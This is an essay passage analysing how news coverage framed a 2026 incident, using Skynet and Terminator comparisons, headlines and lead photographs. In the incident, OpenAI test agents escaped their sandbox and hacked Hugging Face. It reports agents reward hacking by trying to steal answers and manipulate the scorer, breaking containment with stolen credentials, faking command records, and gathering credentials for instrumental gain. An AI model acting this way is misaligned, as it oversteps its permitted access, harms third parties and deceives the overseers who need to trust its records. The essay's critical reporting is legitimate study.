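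Their "Skynet Day" is 22 July, which is neither the day of the attack nor the day OpenAI admitted it in the United States. They call the name "the new shorthand" without saying who uses it. Hindustan Times' *Not Skynet — yet* attributes the name to "some in the AI safety community". If that is right, some of the people most worried about AI chose this reference to the film, as skluug had urged them to, rather than having it imposed on them by picture editors and tabloids.

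Kellman and Bahr also recall the alien queen in *Aliens* working out how to use a lift, the velociraptors in *Jurassic Park* opening a door, and HAL 9000 reading the astronauts' lips. The first two scenes resemble the escape more than Skynet does, because in each an animal gets past a barrier that people trusted. But those animals were hunting people, while the agents were trying to get a better score on a test.

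Kellman and Bahr describe the break-in itself in about two sentences. An advanced model left its sandbox, the sealed environment for the test, and used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's servers. They report that researchers who had long warned of an existential threat felt vindicated, while others saw a need for better defensive engineering. Logan Graham, who heads the team at Anthropic that looks for dangerous abilities in its models, told his staff to "remember this moment" as the first true AI safety incident.

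Kellman and Bahr set the limit that Yglesias wanted in a section headed "'Skynet is coming' — well, sort of", where they write that the films' Skynet "is not at hand". They then retell the plot, in which Skynet acts to preserve itself, and say it sends "an army of cyborgs" back in time, though it sends only one in each of the first two films.

The full text, carried by WTOP, a Washington radio station, never explains what the agents were after, and doesn't mention the scorer or the attempt to cheat. The only machine motive it explains is Skynet's self-preservation, so a reader who wonders why the agents attacked Hugging Face is left with only that explanation. A brief mention that the agents were trying to cheat on a test would have prevented this.

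Roughly the last third of the article is about war. It starts with Cameron's 2023 remark that the weaponisation of AI is the biggest danger, then describes two Israeli systems. Gospel suggests targets for strikes. Lavender ranks people from 0 to 100 by how likely they are to be militants, according to an intelligence officer who used the systems. The Israeli military told the agency that its analysts examine the targets independently. Kellman and Bahr reply "Not quite" to a Reddit user who joked that Skynet had arrived under the pleasant name of Lavender.

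They then quote General Paul Selva, who in 2016 was the second most senior officer in the American armed forces. He imagined a machine "like a Terminator" that would bring complexity and "no conscience" to the battlefield. His "Terminator conundrum" was that technology might make and carry out life-or-death decisions before people had agreed on the law.

People built Lavender, chose to use it and acted on its lists; it didn't escape from anything. The break-in raised different questions, and Kellman and Bahr connect the two subjects only through the film. They could have connected them with Carl Shulman's argument that a takeover would end with AI in control of armed force, but they don't use it.

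Reynolds quotes another of Selva's questions from 2016, which would have suited the break-in better: "How are we going to know what is in [its] mind?" Reynolds also shows that Robert Work, then the deputy defence secretary, used the film for a different purpose, to argue for keeping up with rivals. Work asked how the United States would respond if its competitors' "Terminators" made faster decisions, "even if they're bad". Reynolds worried that such talk hides the ordinary military uses of AI, such as sorting data and suggesting targets. The Associated Press article is a counterexample, since its writers went straight from the film to software of that kind.

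Hürriyet Daily News' *A rogue AI agent sparks Skynet fears*, a shortened version of the agency story, keeps the mentions of Lavender and Selva but omits the plot summary and the line that Skynet is not at hand. Newspapers often shorten agency stories, but here the cuts removed the main caveat and kept the comparison with Skynet.

### The lead pictures

ABC11 put a photograph of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, above the "Skynet Day" article. AsiaOne's *For some, so-called Skynet Day came too close to sci-fi* (2026) has the same text under a 2023 photograph of a phone showing the OpenAI logo, in front of an image made by the company's picture generator. The Vindicator's *Skynet Day* (2026) has an Associated Press photograph whose caption includes the claim that Skynet "looks more and more realistic" but doesn't describe what the photograph shows. Readers therefore saw the same text about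 the Terminator under at least two different pictures, and neither the ABC11 nor the AsiaOne picture shows the Terminator. Publishing one text under different pictures is close to the experiment that would settle the dispute, but nobody assigned the readers at random or asked them anything.

A small sample gives some idea of the wider coverage. It consists of ten reports that news searches on the break-in happened to return, three of them versions of the Associated Press article. Captions, text descriptions and file names are the only basis for the count, and they identify the lead picture in four of the ten:

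| Lead picture | Reports | Outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Company logo | 2 | AsiaOne, Time |
| Person | 1 | ABC11 |
| Building | 1 | The Irish Times |
| Robot or film still | 0 | |
| Not identifiable | 6 | The Vindicator, Axios, Engadget, CBS News, ABC News, ETV Bharat |

The second logo illustrates Time's *What OpenAI's Hugging Face Hack Tells Us About AI's Risks* (2026). The building is OpenAI's San Francisco office, which illustrates *OpenAI says two of its models went rogue* (2026), a *New York Times* report in *The Irish Times*. No picture shows only a screen, though the logo in AsiaOne's picture appears on one.

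The other six could change the result. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) has an illustration by an Axios artist, and ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Its AI Models Were Behind Autonomous Cyberattack On Hugging Face* (2026) credits its picture to a staff member. Either could contain a robot. The picture in Engadget's *OpenAI admits its models hacked Hugging Face on their own* (Moon, 2026) has an uninformative file name. The file name of the picture in ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (2026) suggests only that the picture has to do with OpenAI. CBS News' *OpenAI says its technology, on its own, carried out "unprecedented" hack* appears to reuse an image from a June video about the company's plan to go public.

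Ten reports are too few to show how the press as a whole illustrated the break-in, and the sample includes no British tabloids, where the skull was most common in 2023. But it does include two articles about Skynet that could easily have used the cyborg and instead used a logo and a picture of a chief executive. The most likely explanation is that the break-in involved a company with a logo, a boss and an office to photograph, whereas an extinction warning has no culprit yet. Nadibaidze saw something similar with military AI, where many outlets switched to realistic photographs once suitable ones were available.

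The sample doesn't cover the extinction warnings of September 2026, so it can't show whether editors went back to pictures of robots when the subject was the future again. An Agence France-Presse interview with Yoshua Bengio that month ran with a portrait, but that is only one case.

Science fiction appeared in the text rather than the pictures. The Irish Times' web page carries the plain photograph of an office, but the page's description mentions the "science-fiction potential" that AI companies had warned about. A study of how such references affect readers would have to vary the headlines and captions as well as the pictures.

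A logo doesn't mislead readers about the danger, but it doesn't help them understand it. OpenAI's own account includes a better picture, an animation of an older experiment in which a program playing a boat-racing game circles to collect targets and never finishes the race. It shows a machine scoring well by doing something its makers didn't intend, as happened at Hugging Face, without showing a robot or suggesting malice. A newspaper could print a frame with a one-line caption. But the animation looks harmless, so an editor might reasonably object that it trivializes the event in a different way.

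### *Ex Machina* on the radio

On 20 September 2026, *Cineplexity*, a film discussion from the American public broadcaster NPR, covered how movies about killer AI could help people understand a week of warnings from inside AI companies. The presenter, Elissa Nadworny, opened with clips from *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* and asked two colleagues which films came to mind.

Geoff Brumfiel, who covers science, chose *Ex Machina* (2014) and *2001*. He was interested in how the makers of both machines had good intentions but got consequences they hadn't intended. Scott Detrow said he had been thinking about *The Terminator* for two years. To him, its lesson was that an AI with too much power will seize control and kill people, and he mentioned the growing use of AI in drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Detrow went to weapons within a few sentences, as the Associated Press had done.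 He added that he didn't think AI was anywhere close to seizing nuclear silos.

Brumfiel made the more useful comparison, to *Ex Machina*. In the film, a technology tycoon builds a robot called Ava, who wins a young programmer's trust, uses it to escape and leaves him locked in to die. The ending frightened Brumfiel because viewers realise they never knew what Ava was thinking. He turned directly from the film to the Hugging Face agents and their "zany" messages. Nobody had told the agents to attack the company, he said, but "they were given a task, and this is how they went about it".

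That clause makes clear that the attack grew out of an ordinary assignment, which the "Skynet Day" article never does. Ava has a body and a face that audiences remember, but Brumfiel mentioned her for her unpredictability, and his listeners had no still to look at. He slightly overstated the scale by saying that all 1,200 agents tried to break in.

His comparison is weakest on the point that frightened him, because Ava's thoughts are hidden and the agents left a written record. OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' working notes. In one note that OpenAI published, an agent calls the attack "arguably unauthorized" and then weighs that against reaching its goal. Such notes may not capture everything that drives a model, but people could have read these at the time and mostly didn't. According to OpenAI, an internal team noticed activity on the message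 board in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident in early July didn't know about the board. None of the films the panel discussed is about a warning sign that one team saw but the leaders handling the response didn't know about.

The transcript marks frequent laughter, including at Brumfiel's complaint that the human batteries in *The Matrix* make no thermodynamic sense. Charli Carpenter noticed the same use of film references among people arguing about killer robots, who relaxed when someone mentioned the Terminator. In this conversation, the speakers joked but didn't dismiss the warnings. Nadworny played a clip of Jacob Coxon saying that a rogue AI could "utterly dominate us", and Detrow said it had not landed well with him. Brumfiel admitted that he didn't know what to make of the warnings, and ended by doubting that "The Terminator" scenario was coming "just yet".

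### Writers who welcomed the comparison and critics who didn't

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes a widely read blog on AI, accepted the link to fiction at once. *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) names no film in its headline, then summarizes the test, the escape and the attempt to steal the answers. Willison used "science fiction" to express astonishment that the event was real, whereas Jensen Huang uses the phrase to mean that something is not real.

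Gulf News' *Ever-smarter AI 'breaks out' in test* retold the plot of *The Terminator* and then explained what the film gets wrong. The column said the apocalypse seemed to be arriving "in the least cinematic way imaginable", through software updates, access keys and requests to change passwords. This is close to the conversation Yglesias imagined, but with jokes. A wearier business column, the Irish Times' *OpenAI agent's startling cyberhack* (2026), complained that readers had been "swamped" with Terminator comparisons. It conceded that the agent was no Schwarzenegger with a shotgun, but expected more break-outs.

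Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI companies, wrote in *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* that the system was not trying to take over the world "a la Terminator" but was "just trying to cheat on a test", which he found a bit less scary. He thought it had followed instructions without setting high-level goals of its own. He was still worried, and called for a slowdown or a pause.

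Marcus wrote just after OpenAI's first disclosure, and the August reports make his second point harder to defend. OpenAI found that some agents had stopped reasoning about their own tasks and were collecting access and credentials because these might be useful to the group. That is an instrumental motive in a real system. It is still far from extermination, and Marcus was right about the contrast with the film.

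Johannes Klingebiel, a researcher at a media lab in Bavaria, objected to the "rogue" story itself. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, he pointed out that a company that says its model has "gone rogue" doesn't have to say that it botched its experiment. He thought AI companies benefit from science-fiction "vibes", and that reporters on deadline repeat the companies' version. Both the *New York Times* story in *The Irish Times* and the Associated Press article have "rogue" in the headline. Later reporting supports him on blame. Axios found in OpenAI's own technical report that the company had missed and failed to act on several warning signs. But OpenAI published those findings itself, so it did not keep to the rogue story.

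John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called the disclosure "primarily a public-relations story" in Hindustan Times' *Primarily a PR story*. Like Parmy Olson, he thought that talk of danger advertises AI's power, and he traced OpenAI's use of such talk to 2019. The article's remark that such stories conjure up a rogue Skynet is the reporter's, not Thickstun's. He accepted that models are getting good at finding security flaws. OpenAI had an interest in how the story came out, but METR took no payment for its investigation and confirmed the main events, so the break-in was more than publicity.

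Three months after the disclosure, the journalist Higgins (2026) went further in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*. He blamed "panicked" reactions on a readiness to accept the industry's account uncritically. He argued that the agents were badly restricted and had followed a logical path to an outside server, and he would not call this cheating or hacking. Bad restriction was certainly part of the cause, but the rest of his argument doesn't fit Greenblatt's summary, in which agents tried to manipulate the scorer and practised faking the record of their own commands.

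### How the predictions fared

None of the sceptics here used the association with films to dismiss the break-in as fantasy, though critics such as Piper expect that association to make warnings look like fantasy. Both companies had confirmed the break-in, so the sceptics argued instead about who was to blame and who profited. This suggests that calling something "science fiction" works mainly against predictions, and is much less effective once the thing has happened. But these are all writers and broadcasters, and nobody seems to have measured whether ordinary readers took the break-in less seriously after hearing it called Skynet Day.

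The complaint that the films show the wrong danger held up better, though the robot body was the smaller problem. Many writers mentioned the cyborg only to rule it out, presumably because they expected readers to picture it. The remaining errors were about motive and subject. Accounts described self-preservation instead of cheating, and target lists instead of a failure of containment. Illustrating the story with a photograph of OpenAI's office corrects neither error.

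The science-fiction imagery in this coverage exaggerated only mildly, which is awkward for sceptics who think such imagery inflates a doubtful danger. Kellman and Bahr, Brumfiel, Detrow and the Gulf News columnist all stopped short of saying that Skynet had arrived. The strongest alarm came from people who didn't rely on films to express it, such as Graham, and from OpenAI, which called the incident a "warning shot".

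The films did make the event quick to explain, as the defenders of familiar films said they would. Any filmgoer already understands "It broke out", so Kellman and Bahr did not have to describe sandboxes. The comparison was easier to make than it had been in June, when an Indian news agency tried it without an event that fit as well. Bhattacharya (2026), in *AI poised at threshold of 'Terminator' moment*, linked a video of a dancing robot hitting a boy in China to Anthropic's warning that AI might build its own successor, and admitted that mixing them with a science-fiction film "may be preposterous".

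Drezner's account implies that people should need the films less as real incidents accumulate. Yet in the first week, the biggest incident so far prompted more references to films than any warning had. By August there were signs of a change. The Hindustan Times explainer opens with Skynet waking up at 2:14 a.m., but most of the rest covers models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot that had escaped their tests or acted online in ways their developers hadn't approved.
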